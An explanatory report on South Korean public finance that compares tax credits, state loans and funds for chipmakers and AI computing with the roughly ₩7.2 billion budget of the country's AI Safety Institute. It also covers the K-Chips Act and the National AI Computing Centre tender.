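# South Korea's spending on chips and AI computing compared with the budget of its AI Safety Institute

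## What kinds of public money are being compared?

South Korea's government proposed to spend ₩10.1 trillion on artificial intelligence in 2026, in addition to the tax credits and loans it offers chipmakers. The country's AI Safety Institute, which studies the risks of AI systems and is part of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), had an operating budget of about ₩7.2 billion in 2025.

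The ratio of the two figures means little, partly because they belong to different years. Most Korean announcements about chips and AI also combine several kinds of money, such as grants, tax breaks, bank loans and private investors' pledges, into one total in trillions of won, while the institute's budget consists of only one kind.

### Four kinds of support

Direct budget spending is money that a ministry pays out. The 2026 budget proposal included AX-Sprint 300 ("AX" is Korean officials' shorthand for AI transformation), a programme to put AI into 300 everyday products, such as a mirror that analyses skin. Asia Economy's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI, 35.3 Trillion Won for R&D* (2025) reported that ten ministries planned grants and subsidies of ₩1 billion to ₩4 billion per product. Taxpayers bear the whole cost of such a grant in the year it is paid, and the company does not pay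 it back. Taxpayers also bear the whole cost in the year of payment when the state buys things for itself, but the state then owns what it bought. The proposal set aside ₩2.08 trillion to buy 15,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models. The institute's money is also direct spending, and it comes from the science ministry.

A tax credit is money the state never collects. If the credit were 10% (an invented rate; the K-Chips Act of 2023 raised the real ones), a chipmaker that bought ₩10 billion of equipment would subtract ₩1 billion from its tax bill. The treasury would lose that revenue when the company settled its tax, usually the year after the investment, and the company would never repay it. The total cost isn't fixed in advance because it depends on how much companies invest, and a simple credit like this helps only companies that owe tax.

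Economists call such forgone revenue a tax expenditure, and it gets less scrutiny than spending does. Asia Economy's *National Finance Act Passage Strengthens 'National Assembly Control Over Finances'* (2026), an article on a report by National Assembly Budget Office analyst Yang Sungmin, described tax expenditures as having been "relatively in a blind spot" compared with the spending budget. A change to the National Finance Act, which the Assembly passed in January 2026, increases scrutiny slightly. When the share of national tax that the state gives up exceeds a legal ceiling, the government must now attach the details and its reasons to the budget bill. Legislators still don't vote on the amount, and Yang thought the effect would depend on how faithfully the government carried out the law.

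Policy finance covers loans, guarantees and share purchases by state banks and public funds. A single programme can include both policy finance and grants, as AX-Sprint 300 did with ₩200 billion of loans. A loan costs the state much less than the amount lent. If a state bank lends ₩100 billion at two percentage points below the market rate, it gives up about ₩2 billion a year in interest, and the ₩100 billion comes back unless the borrower fails. A guarantee costs nothing when the bank signs it but may cost the full sum later. Shares may bring the state a loss or a profit, and it will not know which for years. The bank takes any loss first, and taxpayers pay if the state has to replenish the bank's capital. Counting a ₩100 billion loan as ₩100 billion of support therefore greatly overstates its value, but counting it as zero would also be wrong, especially if it goes to a young company to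 which no private bank would lend.

Some investment pledges include money from outside the government's budget. Suppose the treasury puts ₩1 billion into a fund, a state bank adds ₩4 billion and private investors add ₩5 billion. The government can truthfully announce a ₩10 billion fund, though only a tenth of it is budget spending. Private investors bear the cost of their half and expect to get it back with a return over the life of the investments. The state bears the cost of its own half, plus any private losses it has agreed to absorb. Some of the private money might have gone to the same companies anyway, in which case the fund adds less than ₩5 billion in private investment.

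The main Korean case is the National Growth Fund, a public-private fund for chips, AI and other strategic industries. In August 2025 the government described it as worth more than ₩100 trillion over five years, and the target has since risen to ₩150 trillion. Only a small part of this passes through the annual budget, but the fund was still among the items the parties bargained over in late 2025, according to *National Assembly passes 727.9 trillion won budget for next year* (Kim, 2025).

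### Totals that cover several years

The fund's total covers five years, while a budget authorises spending for one. Comparing the two directly makes the fund look five times too large, even before accounting for its mixture of money. Dividing the total by five gives only a rough annual figure, because funds rarely invest at an even pace and a government may promise most of the money for years when someone else will be in office.

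The period a figure covers is not always clear either. Asia Economy's account of the 2026 proposal gives ₩2.6 trillion as that year's money for spreading AI through industry, daily life and public services. The same paragraph gives ₩6 trillion for core industries over five years, an average of ₩1.2 trillion a year. The projects listed after that, including self-driving cars, autonomous ships, AI chips for devices and AX-Sprint 300, add up to about ₩3.9 trillion, 50% more than the one-year total they seem to belong to. The most likely explanation is that several of the project figures are multi-year totals that the article doesn't label as such.

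A headline figure can also overstate spending when the money is entirely public. In its 2027 budget, the government proposed a ₩162.3 trillion Future Fund to hold the extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Budget reaches 825 trillion won after bipartisan deal* (2026) reported that ₩45.4 trillion of this (28%) would finance projects, ₩12.5 trillion would hold down government borrowing, and ₩104.4 trillion would stay in reserve. Before the fund existed, the parties agreed to raise the amount for reducing borrowing to ₩17.5 trillion.

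### The budget year

Korea's fiscal year is the calendar year. Article 54 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* requires the executive to submit its budget bill at least 90 days before the year begins, and the National Assembly to decide on it at least 30 days before, by 2 December. Ordinary law sets an earlier deadline for the government, 120 days before the year begins, or 3 September. The cabinet approved the 2026 proposal on 29 August 2025 and the 2027 proposal on 1 September 2026. Asia Economy's *Rushed Budget Bill Timeline to Be Advanced* reports critics' complaint that legislators see the government's plans only when they are nearly final, and an attempt by the conservative People Power Party to change the law.

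The Assembly reviews the proposal from September. Standing committees examine the budgets of the ministries they oversee, with the science committee taking the science ministry's, and a special budget committee then reviews the whole budget. The Assembly moves more money than the change in the total suggests. For 2026 the parties cut about ₩4.3 trillion, including some from AI projects and policy funds, and spent ₩4.2 trillion of it elsewhere, so the final budget of ₩727.9 trillion was only ₩0.1 trillion below the proposal. For 2027 they cut about ₩6.2 trillion and added about ₩10.3 trillion, the Assembly's largest net increase ever. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026) puts the final total at ₩825 trillion. Figures from a September proposal, such as the ₩10.1 trillion for AI in 2026, may therefore differ from the enacted ones.

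The 2026 budget was the first in five years to pass on time. If the Assembly has not passed a budget when the new year starts, the government can spend on the basis of the old one. Kim Jong-hwa's *What Is the 'Junyesan' with the Possibility of Execution* explains this arrangement, which Koreans call a *junyesan*. It would matter more to a small, young body than to a large programme, because the small body could count only on last year's amount.

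During the year the government can ask for more money through a supplementary budget, and growth rates depend on whether the earlier year's total includes it. The science ministry's proposed 2027 budget of ₩29.6 trillion was 18.5% above 2026, according to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026). Three months later the Assembly enacted ₩29.7 trillion, only ₩0.1 trillion more, but The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) gave the increase as 24.8%. The two rates use different 2026 totals. Money Today compared the proposal with the budget after its supplement, whereas 24.8% matches the original ₩23.8 trillion that Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), a review of Korean science policy, gives for the ministry. The difference implies that the supplement added about ₩1.2 trillion to the ministry's budget.

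The starting year matters just as much. Government research spending fell from ₩31.1 trillion in 2023 to ₩26.5 trillion in 2024, then recovered to ₩29.6 trillion in 2025 and ₩35.5 trillion in 2026. The 2026 figure is 20% above 2025 and 14% above 2023.

### Who decides

The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) is responsible both for building Korea's AI capacity and for the AI Safety Institute, the main public body that examines AI's risks. It funds the institute and holds the largest share of the government's AI money. Money Today puts that share at about ₩9.4 trillion in the 2027 proposal, or 57% of the total, which implies around ₩16.5 trillion for AI across all ministries.

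The industry ministry looks after manufacturers, including chipmakers, and takes part in programmes such as AX-Sprint 300 that bring AI into factories and products. The Ministry of Planning and Budget, which reports to the prime minister, draws up the government's budget proposal. The finance ministry did this until a recent reorganisation, and it still handles tax policy. The two largest forms of non-repayable help to chipmakers are therefore now split between two ministries, with the budget ministry handling grants and the finance ministry handling tax credits.

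The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, sits above the ministries and steers money that they hold. According to the Japanese agency's review, an earlier AI committee mostly gave advice and had little power to coordinate ministries, while the present one decides on the main policies and can settle matters between departments.

Its stronger role dates from the presidency of Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025 after Yoon Suk-yeol was removed by impeachment. Lee also raised the science minister to deputy prime minister, a rank the post had not had for 17 years. The institute opened under Yoon in November 2024, and the ₩7.2 billion came from his 2025 budget. The 2026 budget was the first under Lee, though ministries had begun work on it before he took office. Han Byung-do, the ruling party's floor leader, called the 2027 budget the first for which Lee's administration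 took full responsibility from start to finish.

### Units and the exchange rate

Korean counts large numbers in steps of ten thousand, which regularly causes translation errors. The unit 억 (*eok*) is ₩100 million, so reading it as "billion" makes an amount ten times too large. Ten thousand 억 make one 조 (*jo*), or ₩1 trillion. In a Korean document, the institute's ₩7.2 billion is 72억, and the ₩10.1 trillion for AI is 10조 1,000억.

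Rounding can also hide changes in the institute's funding. Newspapers usually give ministry budgets to the nearest ₩0.1 trillion, so a reported figure can be off by up to ₩50 billion, about seven times the institute's funding for a year. The science ministry's AI funding was ₩9.4 trillion in both the 2027 proposal and the enacted budget, but the institute's share could have doubled or disappeared between the two without changing that figure. Only the budget's individual lines would show whether it changed.

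The dollar closed at ₩1,326.2 on 2 December 2026, the day the Assembly passed the 2027 budget, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs* (2026). At that rate, ₩1 trillion is about $754 million, and the institute's ₩7.2 billion is about $5.4 million.

The exchange rate has moved too much in 2026 for dollar figures to be reliable for comparisons over time. The Korea Times' *Won strengthens on robust exports, increased dollar supply* (2026) gives an average of ₩1,528 per dollar for June and ₩1,342.6 for the first twelve trading days of October. In June the same ₩1 trillion was worth only about $654 million. Press reports converted the 2026 budget to $496 billion when it passed and the 2027 budget to $621.4 billion a year later, a rise of 25%, but in won the budget grew by 13%.

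## What do chipmakers get from the K-Chips Act and the ₩26 trillion and ₩33 trillion packages?

Korean chipmakers gain far more from tax credits than from the two support packages. The government expects its tax credits for investment and research to cost ₩27.1 trillion in 2027 across all industries, a figure that is high mainly because of the chip boom. It announced a ₩26 trillion package in May 2024 and enlarged it to ₩33 trillion in April 2025, covering about three years. Roughly two-thirds of that money is loans, and neither total includes the tax credits.

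### How the investment credit works

The K-Chips Act of March 2023 raised the rates of an existing tax credit. The law firm Goodwin (2023) described it as a response to the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that subsidises chip plants. A second amendment, which Koreans also call the K-Chips Act, raised the rates again in February 2025, this time only for chips.

The size of the credit depends first on what the company buys. In 2026 the credit is 1% to 10% of the cost of general investment, 3% to 12% for "new growth" technologies, and 15% to 30% for "national strategic technologies" (이, *국가전략기술 사업화시설 61→64개…세액공제 최대 30% 적용*). Large companies get the lowest rate in each range. The finance ministry keeps a list of qualifying strategic facilities, and in early 2026 it moved to expand the list from 61 to 64. One addition was equipment for making the materials and parts of multi-chip modules,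 which hold several chips in one package. The strategic technologies also include batteries and some medicines, and PwC (2025) listed artificial intelligence among that year's additions.

A chipmaker can gain more from moving an investment into a category with a higher tax credit rate than from an increase in the rate itself. Samsung Electronics is spending ₩20 trillion on a research complex at Giheung, south of Seoul, which it plans to complete by 2030. At the general rate of 1%, the project would have earned a credit of about ₩200 billion. At the chip rate of 20%, it could earn up to ₩4 trillion, according to a calculation for the newspaper Seoul Shinmun by 강 and 조 (2026) in *삼성 반도체 세제 혜택만 13조… “기업 혼자만의 성과 아니다”*.

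The rate then depends on the company's size. Mid-sized and large chipmakers get the same rate, and small firms get a higher one. The table applies each rate to a ₩10 trillion fabrication plant and to ₩10 billion of equipment, since no small firm builds a plant that size. It assumes the whole cost qualifies.

| Rules in force | Large firms' rate | Tax saved on a ₩10 trillion plant | Small firms' rate | Tax saved on ₩10 billion of equipment |
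| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just before the 2023 Act | 8% | ₩0.8 trillion | 16% | ₩1.6 billion |
| After the 2023 Act | 15% | ₩1.5 trillion | 25% | ₩2.5 billion |
| After the 2025 increase | 20% | ₩2.0 trillion | 30% | ₩3.0 billion |

In 2021 the tax credit rate for chip plants was 3%, which would have saved a large company ₩0.3 trillion on the same plant. At today's 20% rate, a large chipmaker that buys ₩36 billion of equipment earns a credit equal to the AI Safety Institute's 2025 operating budget.

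The 2023 Act also temporarily let a company that invested more in 2023 than it had before claim a further 10% on the increase. If, for illustration, ₩4 trillion of the ₩10 trillion were an increase, the company would save ₩0.4 trillion on top of the ₩1.5 trillion. Asia News Network's *Korean chips act aims to extend tax cuts for local chipmakers* put the maximum for a large company at 25%, which would be ₩2.5 trillion here.

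Companies claim a separate credit for research on strategic technologies, based on what they spend on the research itself, such as researchers' pay. The credit is 30% to 40% of that spending for large and mid-sized firms and 40% to 50% for small firms. A large company that spends ₩1 trillion on research therefore saves ₩300 billion to ₩400 billion, at least 1.5 times what it would save by spending the same sum on a plant.

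Both credits have expiry dates, which the state keeps extending. They were due to lapse at the end of 2024, and The Korea Times (2024) reported that the finance ministry planned to extend them to 2027. The February 2025 amendment extended the research credit for strategic technologies to the end of 2029 and the one for chips to the end of 2031, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'5%p Increase in Tax Credit for Semiconductor Companies' K-Chips Act Passed* (2025).

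### When a company owes too little tax

A company that owes no tax gets nothing from the credit that year. Korea sets a minimum tax, which a company must pay however many credits it holds. Suppose the owner of the ₩10 trillion plant earns its ₩2 trillion credit but owes ₩1.5 trillion in tax before credits, and its minimum tax is ₩0.7 trillion. It can use ₩0.8 trillion of the credit and carry the remaining ₩1.2 trillion into later years.

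Samsung made heavy losses in the chip slump of 2023 and paid no corporate tax in 2024. In 2025 it had an operating profit of ₩43.6 trillion, but it could use its old losses and unused credits to reduce the tax on it. 강 and 조 found ₩6.55 trillion of tax credits in its accounts for that year and a total corporate tax figure of minus ₩250.5 billion.

A large, profitable company can wait a year or two for its tax credit, but a young company that keeps making losses may wait much longer. 이데일리's *1조 투자하느라 적자 나니 세액공제 '0원'…"제3자 공제권 양도 절실"* (2026) describes how the companies that invest most heavily can get no credit, because the investment itself pushes them into loss. The company in its headline invested ₩1 trillion and received no credit. The proposed remedy is to let such a company transfer its credit to another. A profitable buyer would pay cash for the credit and use it at once, so the treasury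 would lose the revenue earlier than it does now.

The government has since proposed a second tax credit, based on output. Its August 2026 tax plan would give companies in six industries, including chips, a fixed sum for each unit they make and sell in Korea. The sum would be up to 50% larger outside the capital region. 박 (2026) explained in *'한국판 IRA' 시동…반도체·로봇·배터리 등 생산기업에 세제 혜택* that a company could not combine this credit with the investment credit, and that the government had not yet decided which chips would qualify or how much each would earn. The credit would run for ten years and shrink over the last three. Because it is also deducted from tax, it would help a loss-making company no more than the existing credit does.

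### What the credits cost the treasury

The government estimates this tax relief in its tax expenditure budget, a list of forgone revenue attached to the budget bill. For 2027 it forecasts ₩16.6 trillion in investment credits and ₩10.5 trillion in research credits. Together they make up 25.8% of all national tax relief, by 吳's (2026) calculation in *韓國27兆半導體稅務減免 引發成果分配與社會回報質疑*. The article's headline describes the ₩27 trillion total as chip tax relief, but both credits are open to every industry, and the forecast doesn't separate chips from the rest.

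A rough calculation suggests that Samsung and SK hynix, the country's other large chipmaker, account for much of it. ZDNet Korea's *AI 예산 10조원 돌파했지만…"반도체·인프라 편중 여전"* (2026) put their combined capital spending at about ₩70 trillion. If all of that were spent in Korea and qualified for the 20% rate, it would earn ₩14 trillion in credits, or 84% of the ₩16.6 trillion. The true share is uncertain because some of the spending may not qualify and companies also use credits left over from earlier years.

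*내년 국세감면 105조…대기업 몫 1년 새 2.3배↑* (김, 2026) puts the cost of investment and research credits at ₩3.5 trillion in 2025, ₩10 trillion in 2026 and ₩23.7 trillion in 2027. These figures appear to cover only the largest business groups, which would explain why the 2027 figure is below ₩27.1 trillion. Those groups' total tax relief for 2027 is ₩24.6 trillion.

Higher rates explain only a small part of that growth. Raising the rate from 15% to 20% makes a credit one-third larger, but the amount large groups claim has risen almost sevenfold in two years. An official attributed the increase to better company results in the chip boom. Higher profits mean higher tax bills, against which companies can use credits they built up when they owed little tax. The ₩6.55 trillion in Samsung's 2025 accounts exceeds the ₩3.5 trillion the government counted for all large groups that year, probably because companies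 record a credit when they expect to use it, while the treasury counts it when they file a return.

The two K-Chips amendments account for 12 of today's 20 percentage points of tax credit, since a large chipmaker would have had an 8% credit anyway. On ₩70 trillion of qualifying investment, those 12 points come to ₩8.4 trillion a year in forgone revenue. When the second amendment was before the Assembly in early 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *'K Chips Act' Passes National Assembly Tax Subcommittee* estimated that its five extra points would save Samsung about ₩2 trillion a year and SK hynix about ₩500 billion. Those savings imply combined qualifying investment of ₩50 trillion a year, so the estimate is already too low if the two companies now spend ₩70 trillion.

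### The ₩26 trillion package of May 2024

Then finance minister Choi Sang-mok announced the first package on 23 May 2024. KED Global's *South Korea pledges $19 billion support package to revitalize chip sector* (2024) noted that it was much larger than the ₩10 trillion plan the government had announced earlier that month. The package had four parts totaling about ₩25.6 trillion.

The largest part was ₩17 trillion in low-interest loans from the state-owned Korea Development Bank. The loans were to run for three years, and the state planned to put up to ₩2 trillion into the bank by 2027 to support them, half in cash and half in other assets. Large companies would pay 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points less than on an ordinary loan, and small and mid-sized firms 1.2 to 1.5 points less, according to The Asia Business Daily's *18 Trillion KRW Financial Package to Boost K-Semiconductor Launches Next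 Month*. If the bank lent the full ₩17 trillion, borrowers would save between ₩136 billion and ₩255 billion a year, depending on who borrowed. The owner of a single ₩10 trillion plant saves about ten times as much in tax.

Another ₩1.1 trillion was for a fund to buy shares in firms that design chips without making them ("fabless" firms) and firms that supply chipmakers with materials, parts and equipment. The Financial Services Commission's *KRW300 Billion Fund to be Newly Created* (2023) had announced ₩0.3 trillion of this in June 2023, almost a year earlier.

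The state planned to spend a little over ₩5 trillion on research and training in 2025–27. This is ordinary budget spending, but the state had spent ₩3 trillion on research over the previous three years, so the increase was about ₩2 trillion.

The remaining ₩2.5 trillion was for infrastructure, mainly at Yongin, south of Seoul, where Samsung and SK hynix are building a cluster of plants. It was to help pay for a wider road and a water pipeline, among other things. The government planned to exempt both from the feasibility study that large public projects normally need. It also planned to share the cost with bodies such as the state water company, so some of the ₩2.5 trillion may come from outside the budget. Even if all of it were new budget money, the package would add at most ₩4.5 trillion in spending, about 17% of the headline figure.

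The package had no direct subsidies for chipmakers. In The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Comprehensive Support Plan for Semiconductor Ecosystem'*, Choi said that countries without chip plants offer cash to attract them, whereas in Korea "tax support serves as a form of subsidy". Kim Ki-tae, the official who designed the loan programme, also cited cost. He said in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* that the state's finances limited what it could give away, and that low-interest loans had proved more effective for a small outlay than subsidies would have been. He gave no figures for this comparison, and Korea had not tried subsidies.

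### The ₩33 trillion package of April 2025

Eleven months later the government added ₩7 trillion. In *South Korea unveils $23 billion support package for chips*, Yim and Lee (2025) reported for Reuters that President Trump was about to announce a tariff on imported chips. A bill to support the industry was stuck in the National Assembly, and a finance ministry official said the government drew up the plan because it feared missing the right moment if it waited for the bill.

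The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Support Expanded from 26 Trillion to 33 Trillion* broke the increase into ₩3.5 trillion for materials, parts and equipment, ₩2.1 trillion for infrastructure, and ₩1.2 trillion for next-generation chips and training. It also reported that the loan programme would grow by ₩3.4 trillion to ₩20.4 trillion, and that a new subsidy would cost ₩0.1 trillion. The loan increase and the subsidy add up to the ₩3.5 trillion for materials, parts and equipment, so that money is probably almost all loans.

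The table compares the two packages. Its April 2025 amounts for research and infrastructure are the 2024 figures plus the announced increases.

| Item | May 2024 | April 2025 | Kind of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-bank loans | ₩17 trillion | ₩20.4 trillion | Companies repay it |
| Chip investment fund | ₩1.1 trillion | ₩1.1 trillion | Purchase of shares |
| Research and training | just over ₩5 trillion | about ₩6.2 trillion | Budget spending, partly a continuation |
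| Infrastructure | ₩2.5 trillion | about ₩4.6 trillion | Budget spending and public companies' money |
| Subsidies to smaller suppliers | none | ₩0.1 trillion | Grants |
| Total of the lines | about ₩25.6 trillion | about ₩32.4 trillion | |

The government said that ₩2.5 trillion of the ₩7 trillion increase, or 36%, was additional budget money. It provided only ₩0.5 trillion of this immediately, through the 2025 supplementary budget, including ₩0.2 trillion in capital for the state bank. Verdict gave a larger figure of more than ₩4 trillion in fiscal money by 2026, which probably includes spending from the 2024 plan.

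The largest identifiable share of the new budget money went to burying power lines at Yongin and Pyeongtaek, another chip centre, which costs ₩2.4 trillion. The state electricity company was paying ₩0.4 trillion, ₩0.2 trillion had already been spent, and ₩1.8 trillion remained. *Government set to shoulder more of financial burden for Yongin chip cluster* (The Korea Times, November 2024) reported that the government was considering paying the ₩1.8 trillion itself. Its plan at the time covered 50%, and in April 2025 it settled on 70%, or about ₩1.2 trillion. It also doubled the limit on state aid for other infrastructure, such as water supply, to ₩100 billion for clusters with more than ₩100 trillion of investment. The new limit is still small compared with the nearly ₩4 trillion that wastewater treatment at Yongin will cost.

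The ₩0.1 trillion subsidy was the first cash support for chip investment. Samsung and SK hynix could not apply, but small and mid-sized makers of important materials, parts and equipment could recover 30% to 50% of a new investment, up to ₩15 billion per project and ₩20 billion per company. Unlike the tax credit, a subsidy also helps suppliers that make no profit.

It isn't clear how much of the ₩33 trillion had reached companies by late 2026. The bank began lending in the second half of 2024, and Kim Ki-tae said the programme was fully running in 2025 but gave no amounts. The industry ministry released ₩130 billion of investment support for smaller suppliers in July 2025, according to Financial News' *Government Releases 130 Billion Won in Investment Support* (2025). The loan programme has also grown into the National Growth Fund, which plans ₩50 trillion of cheap loans of its own. The fund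 approved about ₩6.6 trillion for all its industries in the first three months of 2026, but approved money has not necessarily been paid out. Adding the fund's loans to the ₩33 trillion also risks counting some of the same lending twice.

### The special law and its account

The bill that was stalled in April 2025 had become law by July 2026. Known in Korea as the Special Act on Semiconductors, it gives the industry a legal basis for support that doesn't depend on individual packages. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, was already planning to revise it. He described the existing law as a broad framework and wanted one for carrying out particular large projects, with "the highest level of regulatory exceptions" for companies that invest in them. Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026) reported that the government expected its three largest projects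 to attract about ₩957 trillion in private investment.

The money comes through a special account, which keeps funds for one purpose apart from the rest of the budget. The 2027 budget is the first to fund it, with ₩2.6 trillion. The industry ministry controls ₩2.0963 trillion of that in the budget the Assembly passed in December 2026 (박, 2026, *산업부 내년 예산 13.4조 '역대 최대'…반도체·자원안보 강화*). The science ministry had ₩466 billion in the September proposal. Together, these amounts make up nearly all of the account.

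Most of the account, ₩1.5 trillion, will go to a new chip cluster in Honam, the south-western region around Gwangju. The planned total is ₩6 trillion over four years, according to 세계일보's *반도체 초격차 유지 2.6조 특별회계 신설… '포스트반도체' 미래먹거리에 41조 투자* (2026). The rest of the account goes mainly to chip research, infrastructure and help for companies that move into the clusters.

Some of the account's money is new, but how much is uncertain. 최 (2026) reported in *반도체 초격차 3.4조 투입…피지컬 AI 3조 지원 '승부수'* that the government's total budget for chip production sites, research and training rose from ₩1.3 trillion in 2026 to ₩3.4 trillion in the 2027 proposal. That increase of ₩2.1 trillion is smaller than the ₩2.6 trillion account, so if the whole account counts towards the ₩3.4 trillion, at least ₩0.5 trillion of the account replaces earlier chip spending. At the science ministry, the new ₩466 billion arrived in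 the same year that a ₩470.8 billion special account for energy and resources ended, according to 이 (2026) of the news agency Newspim. The two accounts may pay for quite different work, but replacing one with the other added no money to the ministry's budget.

The same budget ends the rule against cash for large companies. It creates a ₩700 billion subsidy that will cover up to half the cost of equipment when large and mid-sized firms make big investments outside the capital region. *메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조 ‘올인’… 호남 반도체 위한 특별회계 신설* (이, 조 and 김, 2026) described it as a way to draw major investors to the provinces. The subsidy isn't only for chips, but a chipmaker that built in Honam could qualify. In 2024 Choi had argued that a country with chip plants doesn't need to offer cash, but the government now wants plants in Honam, which has few of them.

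### Is the support worth its cost?

Supporters compare the packages with what other governments spend. The industry ministry puts fiscal support for chips at ₩152 trillion in China, ₩85 trillion in Japan and ₩80 trillion in the United States. Korea's ₩33 trillion looks small by comparison, particularly since two-thirds of it is loans. But the ministry's figures, as reported, have no dates and no breakdown into grants, loans and tax relief, and the Korean total leaves out tax credits. If credits stayed at the 2027 level, three years of them would cost ₩81 trillion, about the same as the American figure, though the ₩81 trillion covers other industries too. Choi said in 2024 that Korea's tax support was higher than any other country's.

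The industry's weight in the economy is a better-documented argument. Korea exported $141.9 billion of chips in 2024, or 21% of its total exports, according to TelecomLead. This dependence gives it good reason to keep chip factories at home, especially when other countries are paying companies to build elsewhere. The 2023 slump also showed how quickly the industry's income can fall. When the state designed the loan programme in 2024, officials worried that even Samsung might not stay competitive.

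The export figures don't show that the support causes any investment, though. In her review of the 2027 budget, Lee Jung-eun, a senior expert adviser to the Assembly's finance committee, argued that if a company would have built a plant anyway, the credit lowers its tax bill but adds little investment. She wanted the government to compare the extra investment and research with the lost revenue. This is the most important question about the credit, and the boom makes it hard to answer because chipmakers expand when prices are high, whatever the credit rate. The Asia Business Daily reported that the amendment raising the rate to 20% passed by 239 votes to 14, with 4 abstentions, so most legislators approved the increase without first demanding an answer.

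Supporters can reply that chipmakers are often choosing between countries. Samsung and SK hynix can build in the United States and receive American support, so a Korean credit may affect where they invest even if it doesn't change how much. That is plausible, and it is part of the reasoning behind the proposed production credit. The government could test it by comparing the location of projects before and after each change in the credit rate.

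The second objection is that a few companies take most of the benefit. HeadTopics' *법인세 감면 약 30%, 상위 10개 기업에 집중…실효세율 16.6%* reported an analysis of National Tax Service data by the office of Han Chang-min, a legislator from the small Social Democratic Party. The ten companies with the highest sales, including Samsung and SK hynix, received ₩4.25 trillion of the ₩14.36 trillion in corporate tax credits and reductions, or 29.6%. This lowered their tax rate from 23.9% to 16.6% of taxable income, slightly below the average company's 16.9%. The government expects the largest business groups' share of all business tax relief to rise from 16% in 2025 to 49.9% in 2027.

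The design of the credit explains this, and its defenders don't see it as a fault. Companies that invest more receive more, and small firms get a higher rate. Park Jin, a professor at the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, argued in Asia Today's *반도체 공제 대상 확대* (2026) that suppliers would also gain when large firms invest. Some surely do, since large firms need equipment. But tax relief for small and mid-sized enterprises is forecast to rise only from ₩20.3 trillion to ₩20.8 trillion in 2027, while relief for the largest groups is forecast to more than double, and a supplier that is losing money can't use its own credit.

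The third objection is the lost revenue. The government has a strong short-term answer, because it expects national tax revenue to grow from ₩444.8 trillion in 2026 to ₩615.3 trillion in 2027. The share of tax it gives up will therefore fall from 16.3% to 14.5%, below the legal ceiling of 16.6%, even though the amount reaches a record. As a result, the new duty to explain an excess over the ceiling won't apply in the year when the credits cost most. The answer also depends on the boom. If profits fall, companies will use fewer credits, but they will keep the unused ones and claim them in the recovery, so the treasury will pay for some of this boom's credits during the next one.

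A 2026 dispute at Samsung raised the question of what the public gets for its money. Managers and staff were arguing over bonuses from the chip division when an industry ministry official reminded them that the industry had grown out of state research projects in the 1980s and decades of public support, and that the profits were not the work of the company alone. Supporters of the tax credits count the return in jobs, exports and later tax payments. The state could also own part of what it pays for. The 2027 budget introduces research funding in which the state takes shares in the company instead of making a grant, but the much larger tax credits still come without shares.

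In an April 2026 report on AI investment, summarised by ZDNet Korea, the National Assembly Futures Institute, which advises legislators, argued that most public money goes to chips and hardware and too little to AI models and the services companies build on them. It said profits and market power are greatest in those models and services. It also criticised the government for measuring success by inputs, such as the number of processors bought or the floor area of data centres.

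## What has the state bought with its computing centre and GPU programme?

The government measures its AI spending in processors and floor space, which belong mostly to two science ministry programmes. Under the first, the ministry buys GPUs and makes them available to Korean companies and researchers. The second is the National AI Computing Centre, a data centre at Haenam in the far south-west, owned by a joint company of public and private investors. By December 2026 the GPU programme had received money for about 25,000 GPUs, and the government planned to buy 10,000 more in 2027. The computing centre was under construction.

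### The first design, and why no company bid

The Ministry of Science and ICT made its case for the centre in *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (February 2025). In 2023 all of South Korea had 1,961 H100s, the Nvidia GPU then usually used to train large models, while Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each. One Korean company took 120 days to train a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 512 H100s. A large foreign company trained one with 405 billion parameters in 54 days on about 16,000.

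The Chinese company DeepSeek had just claimed to have built a strong model with only 2,000 GPUs of a slightly weaker type. A Korean technology executive whom the ministry consulted thought this gave hope to countries with few chips. The ministry pointed out that all of Korea had about 2,000 GPUs, and concluded that the shortage was serious.

Under the plan, a joint company would build and run the centre. Public and private investors would each buy up to ₩200 billion of its shares over six years, and the company would borrow the rest from state and commercial banks. The government capped policy loans at ₩2.5 trillion for 2025–27, and companies that built their own AI data centres could borrow whatever the centre left over. The ministry planned to take bids from January to May 2025, set up the company in the third quarter and start building in the fourth.

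No company bid in May 2025, and none bid when the ministry tried again in June. Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid* attributed this to the terms, which would have given the state 51% of the shares even though the project manual said that private partners would mainly run the business. Because so much of the money was public, the government could also have classed the company as a public institution, further reducing the partners' freedom.

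Companies also complained about a clause that obliged them to buy the state's shares whenever the government asked. If the state's ₩200 billion of shares fell in value to ₩100 billion and the partners had to pay the original price, they would lose ₩100 billion on those shares as well as the loss on their own. The partners would have carried most of the risk even though the state would have had majority control.

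Another condition was that Korean-made chips, mainly neural processing units (NPUs, which are designed specifically for AI), should make up as much as half of the centre's processors by 2030.

Baek Eun-kyung, an AI professor at Ewha Womans University, doubted that better terms would be enough, because Korea has few specialists in large computing systems. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, later recalled that companies had also doubted that AI data centres would make money. The third tender supports both doubts to some extent, since only one group bid even after the ministry had promised easier terms.

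### The winning bid

The third tender ran from 8 September to 21 October 2025. Officials had earlier discussed cutting the state's stake to below 49%, softening the buyback clause and possibly dropping the rule on Korean chips. The only bidder was a group led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company. The group also includes Samsung Electronics, Samsung C&T, the internet companies Naver Cloud and Kakao, the telecoms company KT, and the regional government of Jeonnam-Gwangju, where Haenam lies.

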